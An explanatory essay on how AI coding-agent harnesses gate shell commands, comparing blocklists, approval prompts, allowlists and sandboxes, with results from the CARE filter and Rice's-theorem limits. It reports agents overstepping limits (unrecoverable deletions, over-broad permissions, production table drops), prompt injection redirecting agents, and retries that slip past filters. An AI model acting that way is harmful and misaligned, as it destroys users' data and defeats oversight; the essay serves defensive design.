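# Blocklists and stronger limits on AI-generated shell commands

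## How a generated command becomes a running program

An AI coding agent is a language model joined to software that acts on what the model writes. The agent does much of its work on a computer through shell commands, which are lines of text that copy files, run tests, install packages or delete things. The software must decide whether to run each command the model writes. It can use a blocklist, a set of rules naming commands to refuse. Stricter methods send every unrecognised command to a reviewer, run only programs and arguments that someone fixed in advance, or confine what any command can affect. These methods act at different stages between the text and the running program, so comparing them requires knowing those stages.

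### The harness

A language model only produces text. The program around it is called the harness. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026), who built one harness and tested ten others by hand, describes a harness's work as a cycle. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions requested in it, sends back the results, and repeats until the work is done. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes nearly the same loop and treats it as common to mainstream harnesses such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. The available actions, which developers call tools, include reading a file, searching the web and running a shell command.

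A shell tool can be as small as one function, as in a sample Microsoft (2026) published for its Agent Framework. The function takes a single string, runs it as a command on the local machine, and returns the printed output, any error messages and the exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded or failed. The sample marks the function as always requiring approval.

The single string is the command string. It has no effect on the machine until the harness acts on it. For this reason, Joshi treats the model as untrusted and describes its reply as "a request, not a decision". The gate is the part of the harness that makes the decision.

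### Why the command may do harm

The gate exists to prevent unwanted effects. An effect is a change to the machine or anything it can reach, or a disclosure of information from either, such as a deleted folder or a password sent to a stranger. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume the user's request is innocent and still find several ways an unwanted effect can happen. The agent can make a mistake or go beyond what the user meant, or text from an untrusted source can redirect it.

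When an agent goes too far, the request was often vague. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) gives the example "prepare the directory for a clean run", which an ordinary user might type and an agent might read too broadly. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) records real cases with the model Claude 4.5 Opus. In one, the user wanted to clear untracked files and build leftovers from a project, and the agent ran a sweeping deletion that removed files nobody could recover. In another, the user wanted access to everything in a folder, and the agent loosened the permissions far more than the task needed. Both cases come from a deliberate search for harmless-looking requests that go wrong, so they show that the failure happens, but not how often.

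Redirection can happen even when the user's request is clear. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes a developer who asks an assistant to tidy up some code. The assistant reads the project's files, including one in which an attacker has hidden instructions. This is usually called prompt injection. The instructions can be ordinary sentences rather than a malicious program, because a model that follows them writes the harmful command itself.

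Wu and colleagues measured how often agents cause harm when nothing checks their commands before they run. They used 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark that gives an agent a legitimate development request in a project where the naive way of fulfilling it does damage. The danger comes from planted instructions in 275 tasks and from the agent's own mistakes on a reasonable request in 174. In the other 233, the user explicitly asks for something that is dangerous given the state of the project. An agent running GLM-5.3-Flash caused the harm in 19.7% of tasks, and one running DeepSeek-V3.2 caused it in 52.7%. Because every task contains a trap, these figures don't show how often agents cause harm in daily work. They suggest that the choice of model matters a lot and that neither model is safe enough to run without a check.

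### From a line of text to a list of strings

Once the gate lets a command string through, the harness hands it to a shell, a program that interprets the command language. The Open Group (2024) publishes the standard for that language as part of POSIX, the common specification for Unix-like systems. Its rules are easiest to follow on an example:

`cat "$HOME"/notes/*.txt`

The program `cat` prints the contents of files. Suppose the user is Ana, her home directory is `/home/ana`, and her `notes` folder holds two text files, `apples.txt` and `bread.txt`. The shell then does the following.

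1. **Tokens.** The shell breaks the line into words and operators, operators being characters such as `|` and `>` that give the line its structure. An unquoted space ends a word, so there are two words here: `cat` and `"$HOME"/notes/*.txt`. The quotation marks, dollar sign and star are all still in place, because the shell substitutes nothing at this stage.

2. **Parsing.** The shell groups the tokens into commands. A line can hold several commands joined by operators, or a loop that repeats one. Ana's line holds a single simple command.

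3. **Expansion of variables.** The shell replaces `$HOME` with the variable's value, `/home/ana`. At this same stage it works out any arithmetic and performs command substitution, which means running a further command written inside the line and putting that command's output in its place. A line can therefore start one program while the shell is still preparing the arguments of another.

4. **Field splitting.** If a variable's value contains spaces, the shell may break the result into separate pieces, called fields. It does so only where the expansion stood outside double quotes. Had Ana's home directory been `/home/ana maria`, the quotes in her line would have kept the path whole. Without them the path would have come apart at the space, leaving `cat` with two wrong paths.

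5. **Expansion of file patterns.** The star matches any run of characters within a file name, though not a slash or a leading dot. The shell looks in the folder and replaces the pattern with the matching names in sorted order, so one word becomes two.

6. **Quote removal.** The shell drops the quotation marks that were in the original word. The first remaining field is the command name, and the others are its arguments.

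7. **Redirection.** Ana's line has none. If it ended in `> all.txt`, the shell would normally open that file, empty it if it already existed, and send the output there. The operator and the file name would not appear among the arguments.

8. **Starting the program.** The name `cat` contains no slash, so the shell has to find out what it refers to. It considers commands built into the shell and functions defined in the current session, and otherwise searches the folders listed in a variable called `PATH`. It then starts the program it has found and passes the arguments along.

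What the program receives is an argument vector. On Linux the system call that starts a program is `execve`, and the Linux Programmer's Manual page *EXECVE(2)* defines the vector as an array of strings, the first of which by convention names the program's file. *exec(3p)*, the manual page for the POSIX versions of the call, adds that these strings reach the new program as the arguments of `main()`, the function where a program in the C language begins. For Ana's line there are three:

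`["cat", "/home/ana/notes/apples.txt", "/home/ana/notes/bread.txt"]`

They don't show that the model wrote a variable and a star. Ana then saves a third file, `cheese.txt`, and the agent sends the same line again.

| Text files in `notes` | Command string | Argument vector |
|---|---|---|
| `apples.txt`, `bread.txt` | unchanged | three strings: `cat` and two paths |
| `apples.txt`, `bread.txt`, `cheese.txt` | unchanged | four strings: `cat` and three paths |
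| none | unchanged | two strings: `cat` and `/home/ana/notes/*.txt` |

In the last row, no file matches the pattern, so the shell leaves it unchanged, as the standard requires, and `cat` tries to open a file whose name contains a literal `*`.

The argument vector therefore depends on the command's text and on the variables and files that the shell finds when it runs. A gate that reads only the text is missing the other inputs. Even if a gate computes the vector itself, it does so just before the shell does, and a file that appears in between can change the result.

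The vector does not fully determine a command's effects either. If Ana's line ended with `> all.txt`, `cat` would receive the same three strings, but the shell could also erase the existing contents of `all.txt`. A program can also run code stored elsewhere. Some harnesses skip steps 1 to 7 by starting programs from a ready-made vector without a shell.

### Allow, refuse or refer

A gate can allow the command, refuse it, or refer it to a reviewer, who may be a person or another model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) similarly describes a harness's permissions as actions that run automatically, actions that need approval, and prohibited actions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the corresponding rules are called allow, ask, and deny. The harness checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches.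 A broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrower allow rule. Anthropic's documentation also stresses that the harness, not the model, enforces these rules, so written instructions to the model affect what it attempts but not what the harness allows.

The model receives the output of an allowed command and continues. It also continues after a refusal, and may look for another way to achieve the same result. Joshi recommends that the refusal state who or what refused and that the action did not happen, because, he argues, a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. He leaves open whether a model will retry the refused action by writing the command differently.

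When the harness refers a command to the user, work stops until the user answers. Claude Code's prompt shows a short description such as "Run the test suite", followed by the command itself. The user can approve it once, approve it and similar commands in future, hand such decisions to an automatic classifier, or say no. If the user is absent, as in an overnight job, the question would wait indefinitely. Joshi's rule is that the harness should then immediately refuse any command it would otherwise have asked about. In unattended work, a command that needs approval is therefore refused unless an automated reviewer is available to decide.

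A gate is often several checks in a row. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, each check can decide a request, send it on for approval, or pass it to the next check. The gate also needs a default for commands that reach the end without matching any rule.

### Running by default and asking by default

No list of rules can cover every command, so how a system handles unlisted commands matters as much as the list itself. A default-allow system runs them, while a default-ask system sends them to a reviewer. A blocklist used alone is default-allow. A system with an allowlist, which lists the commands that may run without review, normally sends all other commands to a reviewer or refuses them.

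If no rule covers a program that Ana installed yesterday, default-allow lets it run, harmful or not, until somebody writes a rule against it. Default-ask interrupts her about it until somebody writes a rule allowing it. Joshi finds the same trade-off between safety and time in how a gate reads the shell language. A list of unsafe syntax produces fewer questions but lets new syntax through, while a small grammar of approved syntax sends anything new to the user.

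Working harnesses mix the two. Claude Code requires approval for shell commands by default, but runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `cat`, without asking. The user must also approve any command that the harness cannot fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. Some programs, such as `find` and `sort`, have options that write files or run other programs. Claude Code asks before running these with an unquoted star, because the shell might expand the star into a file name that the program would treat as an option, as in Ana's folder. Claude Code also has a mode that skips the prompts, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments where the agent can do no damage.

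*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who ran their agents without per-command approval because the confirmations kept interrupting them. Their machines also held credentials for production databases. During routine debugging, two of the agents issued commands to delete tables on production systems. No production data was lost, because both tables were temporary ones that the developers had created and planned to rebuild. This is a single anonymised account that isn't claimed to be typical, but it shows how frequent approval prompts can lead developers to turn them off.

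Course slides from UT Austin divide the subject into what an agent can access and when it must ask for approval. Confinement limits access, while a blocklist and a reviewer govern approval. We can judge all three, as well as commands fixed in advance, by whether they guarantee that a given effect will not occur and by how much they interrupt the user and block work. A guarantee requires more than a low accident rate. To guarantee that no command will delete Ana's notes, a check must work for every command the model might write and every state the folder might be in when the command runs. Refusing every command would meet that standard, but it would also prevent Ana's agent from running any tests.

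## The case for a blocklist as a first filter

The best argument for a blocklist is that it removes much of the danger with very little overhead, even if it guarantees nothing. A program can compare a command with a set of patterns in well under a millisecond, so the check can run on every command without slowing the agent. The check always gives the same result for the same text, and it can report which rule caused each refusal, so a developer can find and correct a bad rule.

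Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, mainly emphasizes predictability. A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so Madatha thinks a second model cannot be a trustworthy control on the first, and that the controls should be ordinary code that developers can test. But predictable code can be consistently wrong, and a model that errs at a known rate may still be the better check. The advantage of a rule is that developers can find out in advance what it does, and no argument from a model can change its result.

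### Refusals that hold in every mode

Claude Code checks its deny rules first, and they still apply when the user turns off confirmation prompts. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes, from one that asks before most changes to one that skips the prompts, and deny rules block commands in all six. Developers who tire of confirmations, like the three whose agents issued deletions on production databases, can therefore turn off the prompts and still block a few commands. An organisation can also put deny rules in central settings that its staff cannot override. However, if a user has neither central settings nor a team or enterprise login, an extension they install can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block.

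Claude Code refuses a line of several commands more readily than it allows one. A deny rule applies if any command in the line matches, even one inside a loop or a command substitution, but the line runs without a question to the user only if every command qualifies separately. If Ana has a deny rule for `rm`, which deletes files, the rule still applies when the agent writes a line that changes folder and then deletes a file. Claude Code also skips certain programs that only start another program, such as one that adds a time limit, and checks the program they start. Deny rules ignore any variable set at the start of a line, while allow rules ignore only variables known to be safe.

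In its documentation, Anthropic calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". For example, a rule meant to limit a download program to one website can miss a request that puts its options in a different order or keeps the address in a variable. A deny rule covers the form in which the model usually writes a command, but it "isn't a security boundary around the program". For restrictions that must hold, Anthropic points users to the sandbox, where the operating system enforces the limit however the command is written.

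The built-in check on deletions has a similarly modest aim. No mode or allow rule can automatically approve an `rm` command aimed at a critical location. An earlier page, Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, described the check on the filesystem root and the home directory as "a circuit breaker against model error". It is meant to catch the agent's mistakes, and a mistaken command is usually written plainly.

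### A reason for every rule

The blocklist in *shell_risk.rs*, a source file from the project agent-harness-rs, is much shorter. The code sorts commands into four levels: read-only commands, commands that write only to known build and test locations, commands that need approval, and blocked commands. Anything the code cannot prove safe needs approval. The code blocks only a handful of actions that would destroy the agent's own session, such as erasing system folders, overwriting a disk or shutting down the machine. The list is there to stop a weak model from ending its own session by accident. According to the design notes, it is "NOT a host-security boundary", because the commands run in a disposable sandbox that provides the security.

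The code runs two checks on each command, one for allowing it and one for refusing it. If the first check reaches syntax it cannot fully parse, it stops and sends the command for approval. The second keeps scanning through that syntax, so it can still catch a destructive command inside a complicated line. Because doubtful commands go to a reviewer anyway, the blocklist doesn't need to be complete. It can be limited to a short list of clearly disastrous commands, so it seldom blocks useful work.

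Madatha's blocklist is based on attacks on the software supply chain, the packages and scripts that developers download from other people. Madatha traces the rule against downloading a script and passing it directly to a shell to the 2021 compromise of Codecov, a tool for measuring how much of a program its tests cover. The rule against processes that detach and keep running in the background comes from the compromise of ua-parser-js, a JavaScript package, in the same year. The rule against writing to places from which programs start automatically comes from the 2024 backdoor in xz-utils, a compression tool. Other rules are based only on a class of attack, such as changing which scripts the version-control program Git runs automatically. The rules apply to every agent, including those with the widest permissions.

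Linking each rule to the incident that prompted it is a good way to keep a blocklist auditable. Someone who wants to remove a rule can see why it was added, and someone who wants to add one has to give a reason. This doesn't show that the list works, however. Madatha tested the list on 20 strings written to match its patterns, and it caught all 20, but Madatha notes that such a result is no evidence of how well the list works in the field. A list of past incidents also can't include future ones, and adding rules can never make it an exact filter for every possible command.

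### From patterns to a score

The most developed filter of this kind adds up several sorts of evidence, so its result doesn't depend on a single pattern. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first rewrites each command into a standard form. It removes outer wrappers, tidies quotation marks, decodes some common encodings and undoes simple disguises, all without running anything. It then parses the result and gives it four scores between 0 and 1.

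| Score | Weight | What it measures | Example values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.3 | the kind of program, adjusted for its options | reading 0; unknown program 0.35; download 0.40; destruction 1.00 |
| Paths | 0.3 | which files the command names, and whether it reads or writes them | project file 0; system file 0.10 to read, 0.70 to write; stored credentials 0.85 either way |
| Patterns | 0.3 | the strongest match among 139 rules for known risks | up to 1.00 for a rule from a major public catalogue, up to 0.60 for one of the team's own |
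| Structure | 0.1 | risky syntax | ordinary pipe 0.05; running text as code 0.90 |

The path score is CARE's largest departure from a simple list. A list that blocks every command mentioning a system folder would stop an agent from checking which version of Linux it is using. CARE lets the agent read the version file but flags commands that try to write to the folder.

The total is the weighted sum:

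score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

Below 0.15 the command runs. From 0.15 up to 0.35 it gets a warning, and at 0.35 or above CARE refuses it. Liu and colleagues work through a disguised command that would delete a machine's log files. After the rewriting step it scores 0.95 for meaning, 1 for paths, 1 for patterns and 0.90 for structure:

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.975

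That is far above the threshold. A harmless copy of a project to another computer is a closer call. It scores 0.40 for meaning, because it uses the network, and 0.75 for matching a rule about transfers between machines:

0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345

This total is just below the threshold for refusal. CARE can refuse every command that triggers a warning, and in that form it uses no language model. In its full form, it refuses such a command immediately if one piece of evidence is strong enough, such as any access to stored credentials. It sends the other commands that trigger warnings to a language model, which answers "safe" or "dangerous". The model approved the copy.

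If the parser fails on a command that contains a high-risk word, CARE refuses it. Otherwise, CARE still allows unfamiliar commands by default. A program it doesn't recognize, with no other signs of risk, scores 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 and runs.

### How CARE performed

The main test used 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. Most of the dangerous ones came from Atomic Red Team, a public library that imitates real attackers' actions, and from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky code. Most of the safe ones came from NL2Bash, a collection of everyday commands paired with English descriptions. Liu and colleagues had chosen the weights and thresholds using 1,313 other commands, and kept close variants of a command from appearing in both sets.

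They compared CARE with nine other filters and with no filter. The table shows a selection of the results. Recall is the share of dangerous commands that a filter stops, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe commands that it refuses. F1, explained below, combines recall with the accuracy of the refusals.

| Filter | Recall | False positives | F1 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple blocklist of 22 patterns | 17.27% | 0.00% | 29.46% | 0.01 ms |
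| Four-layer rule filter, rebuilt from an earlier design | 57.27% | 0.30% | 72.62% | 0.02 ms |
| Language model judging every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 73.09% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier | 82.27% | 45.90% | 65.58% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without its model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 84.99% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE in full | 75.91% | 0.91% | 85.64% | 2.32 ms |

The full version of CARE has the best F1, and its average delay is too short for a user to notice, though Liu and colleagues measured it on a server with four high-end graphics processors. Only 23 of the 549 commands reached the language model. The model cleared three safe commands, which accounts for the whole drop in false positives from 1.82% to 0.91%, but three commands are too few to show a reliable difference between the two versions.

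The filter also did little damage to ordinary work. On 300 harmless tasks with one command each, an agent solved 57.00% with full CARE and 57.33% with no filter. Given five turns per task, it solved 65.33% either way.

The simple blocklist never refused a safe command, but it missed more than four in five dangerous ones, so a developer who lists twenty dangerous commands should not expect CARE's results. Even without a model, CARE depends less on known patterns than on its path score or its score for meaning. When Liu and colleagues removed the 139 rules from that version, recall fell from 75.91% to 60.91%. It fell to 52.73% without the path score and to 42.27% without the score for meaning.

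In a further test, Liu and colleagues measured harm by giving harmful requests to the model Qwen3-Coder-30B and running the commands it wrote. They ran each of the 600 commands in an isolated container unless the filter refused it. With no filter, 74.83% of the commands succeeded. CARE without its model cut this to 37.33%, the figure given in the paper's abstract. Full CARE cut it only to 52.50%, because its model released commands that the scores had flagged. Liu and colleagues suspect that this model was too lenient because it was also Qwen3-Coder-30B, the same model that wrote the commands. A user therefore has to choose between the version that halves the harm and full CARE, which has a false-positive rate of 0.91%.

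### What an F1 of 85.64% means

An F1 of 85.64% doesn't mean that CARE stops 85.64% of dangerous commands. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and precision is the share of refused commands that really are dangerous. Take equal numbers of dangerous and safe commands, and let *r* be recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Then

F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r* + *f*), which rearranges to *r* = F1 × (1 + *f*) / (2 − F1).

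With CARE's figures, *r* = 0.8564 × 1.0091 / 1.1436, or about 0.756. Roughly 24 of every 100 dangerous commands get through.

Liu and colleagues directly report a recall of 75.91%, close to this estimate. The two figures differ slightly because the test set, which they call balanced, has more safe commands than dangerous ones. The percentages correspond to 167 dangerous commands stopped, 53 missed and 3 safe commands refused, which gives an F1 of 334/390, or 85.64%.

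Real work contains far fewer dangerous commands than the test did. Liu and colleagues imagine 10,000 commands, of which 1% are dangerous. Full CARE would stop about 76 of the 100 dangerous commands and refuse about 90 safe ones. More than half of its refusals would be mistakes, even with a false-positive rate below 1%. A user who finds that most refusals are mistaken may start to override them.

The miss rate depends partly on the chosen settings. When Liu and colleagues lowered the first threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 in the version without a model, recall rose to 96.82%, but the filter then blocked 23.10% of safe commands. The weights may explain this, since they give an unknown program a score of 0.105 and a plain download 0.12, so both run at the old threshold and neither runs at the new one. Doubling the weight on meaning also lifts both kinds of command over the threshold, and it produced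 the same two percentages. Much of what CARE misses therefore seems to be commands that it doesn't recognise or can't tell from normal use. To block them, it would have to stop letting unfamiliar commands run, which would also block nearly a quarter of safe commands.

Recall also varies with the source of the attacks. Liu and colleagues tested three more collections, each paired with an equal number of safe commands. CARE caught about 90% of the commands in a deliberately disguised set, a good result for its rewriting step. On GTFOBins, a catalogue of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse, its F1 was 68.91%, which implies a recall of about 59% by the formula above. On Exploit-DB, an archive of published attack code, its recall works out at about 54%. The simple blocklist reached about 70% there, because published attacks often contain the crude phrases that such lists name. CARE's false-positive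 rate on the three sets ranged from 8% to 13%. The 76% figure comes from one test set, and the same filter could catch a larger or smaller share of attacks from another source.

### Five attempts

CARE checks each command separately, with no record of earlier ones. If it stops 75.91% of dangerous commands and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five dangerous commands gets through is 1 − 0.7591⁵, or about 75%. The chance is about 42% for two attempts and 94% for ten.

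The attempts may not be independent, so the true chance that at least one passes could be higher or lower. CARE's scores are deterministic, so a refused command will be refused again if it is resent unchanged. Attempts at the same goal also tend to resemble each other, and CARE is much better at catching some kinds of attack than others. It caught 35 of 38 commands that targeted credentials, but only 50 of 80 that reached outside the project folder. If all five attempts are of one kind, the chance that at least one passes is about 34% for credentials and 90% for leaving the folder. The average across the seven kinds of attack in the test is about 67%. These figures still assume independence within each kind, and some kinds have very few test commands.

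An agent that looks for another way after each refusal could do better than 75%, because it needs to find only one gap. In the harmless five-turn tasks, full CARE refused four commands, yet the agent solved as large a share of the tasks as it did with no filter. It most likely found other commands that worked. The same ability would help an agent following planted instructions. An attacker can also split a harmful action into steps that each look innocent, and Liu and colleagues place such sequences outside CARE's scope.

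These results support using a blocklist against some accidents more than others. CARE's dangerous commands came from collections of attacks, so no figure here measures accidents directly. The closest is its recall on destructive commands, 23 of 26. An agent that is about to erase a system folder by mistake isn't trying to disguise the command, so a fast rule has a good chance of stopping it. A sweeping deletion inside the project, like the one that destroyed a user's untracked files, is much harder to catch. CARE gives files in the working folder a path score of zero, and it doesn't receive the user's request, so it can't take into account that Ana wanted to keep them.

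The same blocklist only delays the harm when a source keeps producing bad commands, whether that source is a hidden instruction or an agent set on finishing its task. A 24% miss rate is tolerable for a one-time mistake that another check may still catch, but an agent that can keep trying is almost certain to get a bad command through.

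## Whether a blocklist can be complete

A blocklist is complete for a given effect if it refuses every command that would cause that effect. Even CARE let through about a quarter of the dangerous commands in its main test. Adding enough rules to catch the rest is hard in practice because a command's text is a poor guide to its effects, for four reasons. Rice's theorem also rules out a checker that is right about every command. But the theorem rules out less than it may seem to, and a blocklist can be complete if enough of the machine stays fixed.

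### Four gaps between text and effects

The shell changes the text after the gate has read it. Ana's agent could ask for one of her notes in any of these ways:

```
cat /home/ana/notes/apples.txt
cat "/home/ana/notes/apples.txt"
cat ~/notes/apples.txt
```

The shell removes the quotation marks from the second line and replaces the tilde in the third with Ana's home directory, so `cat` receives the same arguments each time. A rule for the exact text of the first line matches only that line. A gate can narrow this gap by putting commands into a standard form before comparing them, as CARE does. To close it, the gate would have to reproduce everything the shell does, or the harness would have to start programs without a shell.

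Many programs can also produce the same effect. Both of these lines copy a file:

```
cp apples.txt copy.txt
cat apples.txt > copy.txt
```

A rule that blocks `cp` doesn't stop a text editor, a backup program or a short script from making the same copy, and a developer might use any of these without meaning to get around the rule. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Anyone can turn a program into a different one that behaves identically, for instance by adding instructions that never run. Infinitely many programs can therefore produce any given behaviour, and no finite list can name them all. This result applies to lists of individual programs. A pattern can match infinitely many commands, and one that matches every command would block every harmful one, but broad patterns also block harmless commands.

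The same text can have different effects on different occasions. `cat todo.txt` prints whichever file of that name is in the current folder. Ana's line with the star printed two notes one day and three the next. The effect can also depend on the shell's settings. In The Open Group's standard, a variable called `IFS` lists the characters at which the shell splits the value of an unquoted variable. If the variable `files` holds `apples.txt,bread.txt`, `cat $files` normally looks for a single file of that name. If an earlier line in the same session set `IFS` to a comma, the same command prints two files. According to GNU's manual for Bash, a widely used shell, an unquoted variable with no value leaves no argument at all, so `ls $folder` lists the current folder if `folder` is empty.

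A command's name may not show what will run, because an alias can make the name stand for other text. Typing `ls`, for example, might run `ls` with extra options. *An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization* (2020) collected about 2.2 million alias definitions from 138,112 code repositories. The total shows that developers often customise their commands, but not how many of the aliases reuse the name of an existing program. Under the standard, a new shell doesn't inherit aliases, so a harness that starts a new shell for each command avoids them unless that shell reads a start-up file that defines them.

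Finally, some commands run other programs. `echo "Today is $(date)"` runs `date` and prints the result as part of a sentence. Whether the other program runs can depend on a variable. In the standard's example, `${x:-$(ls)}`, `ls` runs only if `x` is empty or unset. A gate can at least find the other program's name in the text of these commands, but it can't do so with `make test`, because `make` reads a file in the project and runs whatever commands that file lists under `test`. `make test` might check some arithmetic in one project and rebuild a database in another.

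Engineers can reduce each of these gaps by computing the argument vector, cataloguing what each program does, and fixing the settings. For `make test`, however, the gate would have to read the project's makefile, then the scripts it starts, then the code those scripts load. It would have to work out what an arbitrary program does, which is the problem Rice's theorem concerns.

### Incomplete lists as a recognised weakness

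Security specialists knew about the practical problem long before AI agents existed. Since 2006, the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's public catalogue of mistakes that make software vulnerable, has had an entry, *CWE-184*, for protections that rely on an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. The entry attributes the mistake to developers who list the best-known bad inputs as a quick fix instead of addressing the underlying cause.

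MITRE advises developers not to rely exclusively on detecting disallowed inputs, because there are too many ways to write the same character, especially when different environments interpret it. For example, a list of special shell characters may omit one that is special in only one shell. MITRE also warns that a list may stop well-known attacks but miss slight variations of them. It recommends using these lists only to flag suspicious activity, alongside other protections that recognise good input, such as allowlists.

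The advice is compatible with using a blocklist as a first filter in front of other protections, as agent-harness-rs does. MITRE's entry covers all kinds of software and doesn't estimate how often command blocklists are incomplete. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 real blocklists did not fully block the operations they were meant to block.

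### Rice's theorem

If a developer replaced the patterns with a program that works out what each command would do, that program could not be right about every command. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, so programs that behave identically either all have the property or all lack it. "Deletes the file *f*" is such a property, but "contains the letters `rm`" isn't, because it depends on how the program is written. A simple search can check for those letters. The theorem states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can finish on every program and correctly report whether the program has the property.

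The proof relies on a result about the halting problem that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. The problem is to determine whether any given program will eventually finish or run forever on a given input. Suppose a checker always gave the right answer. One could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will finish, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so no such checker exists.

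The same impossibility carries over to deleting a file.

1. Suppose a checker *D* can read any command and always report correctly whether the command would delete *f*.

2. Take any program *p* and any input *x*. Write a new command, *c*, that does two things in order: it simulates *p* on *x* in isolation, and then it deletes *f*.

3. If *p* finishes on *x*, the simulation ends, *c* goes on to delete *f*, and *D* reports a deletion. If *p* runs forever, *c* never reaches its second part, *f* survives, and *D* reports no deletion.

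4. *D*'s report on *c* therefore reveals whether *p* finishes on *x*. Because anyone could build *c* for any *p* and *x*, *D* would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so *D* cannot exist.

Step 2 has to isolate *p* because otherwise *p* might delete *f* itself and then run forever, and a deletion would no longer show that *p* had finished. Building *c* doesn't require running *p*, since *c* only has to contain a copy of it. Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem is about the results a program computes from its input, not actions such as deleting a file, but this argument covers the deletion directly.

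*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies the same construction to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant. One of its examples shows that even a short, clear program can be hard to certify. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two prime numbers. Nobody has proved it or found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. A command could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and delete Ana's notes if it ever finds an exception. The command is easy to understand, but it is harmless only if the conjecture is true. To certify it as harmless, a checker would have to prove the conjecture.

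### What watching a command can establish

It is easier to confirm that a command deletes a file *f* than to confirm that it doesn't. If the command deletes *f*, someone who runs it in an exact copy of the machine will eventually see the deletion. But if it is still running after a thousand steps and hasn't deleted *f*, it might do so at the next step. Pérez-Acle proves that a complete set of rules exists for what to forbid, but not for what to permit.

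In this narrow sense a blocklist can be complete. It needs only one rule, which is to refuse any command that deletes *f* after some number of steps. This rule covers every command that deletes *f* and no others. But a gate also has to decide when to let a command run. To find that a command doesn't match, the gate would have to check one step, two steps, three steps and so on, and this search never ends if the command runs forever without deleting *f*.

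Disclosures are even harder to detect. Pérez-Acle treats a program as leaking if its published output depends on which of two secrets it holds. If the outputs from running it with each secret differ at the same point, the program certainly leaks. If one output is only shorter so far, that run may have finished or may still be working. Watching therefore can't confirm every leak, or that every safe program is safe. A gate can avoid part of this difficulty by checking something simpler, such as whether a command ever opens the password file. Watching can confirm this because opening a file, like deleting one, is a single act.

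### How far the proof reaches

Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited time and memory, which real machines don't have. A program confined to *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2*ᵐ* different states. If it hasn't deleted *f* after 2*ᵐ* steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever and never delete *f*. In principle, a checker could settle every case by running the program for 2*ᵐ* steps. With 300 bits, less than the memory needed to store 40 letters, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, more than common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle shows that any checker that is always right must take a number of steps of roughly that order on some programs.

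Harnesses often stop a command after a fixed time, which makes the question easier to answer. One can test whether a command deletes *f* within two minutes by running it for that long in a disposable copy of the machine. The copy must match the real machine, because the same command can act differently with other files or settings. Pérez-Acle proves that a check that is always right can't be much faster than this on every command. The proof again uses a command that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough, the command has time to do this before the limit, which makes the prediction wrong. A fast check must therefore sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

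Franco and Gershenson reach a similar result for a whole agent. If the agent's memory, the size of its tools' output and the tools' running time are all limited, a checker can in principle determine whether the agent will ever request a program on a recognisable list of dangerous ones. But this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems.

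All these results concern the worst case. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs aren't much like the commands that agents write, so the simulations provide little direct evidence about daily work. But an ordinary command is unlikely to depend on an unsolved mathematical problem, and Rice's theorem probably explains few of the mistakes that current filters make. The simple blocklist in Liu and colleagues' test, for example, did badly because it had so few patterns. The theorem matters more as a limit on what further work can achieve, especially against someone who writes commands to defeat the checker.

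### Commands that a program can analyse

Many particular commands are easy to analyse. For example, `cp apples.txt copy.txt` needs a readable file called `apples.txt` and leaves its contents in `copy.txt`. *Caruca* (2025) describes Shseer, a tool that combines such facts to work out, without running a shell script, what the whole script would do to the file system. Shseer needs a complete specification of each command, covering what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. The Caruca system produces these specifications automatically by recording the requests a command makes to the operating system and comparing the files before and after the run. A specification learned this way could still be wrong about a case that never came up in those runs.

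*NaSh* (2025) similarly distinguishes the parts of a script that combine commands, which it calls "fully analyzable", from the external programs that the script runs, whose behaviour someone must describe or test. But the shell language has variables and loops, so Rice's theorem applies to it too. An analyser can't answer every question about the combining code, even though it can read all of it. According to *ShellFuzzer* (2024), ABash, an analyser for Bash scripts, may miss problems and report false ones because the language is so dynamic, but it found real bugs in open-source projects.

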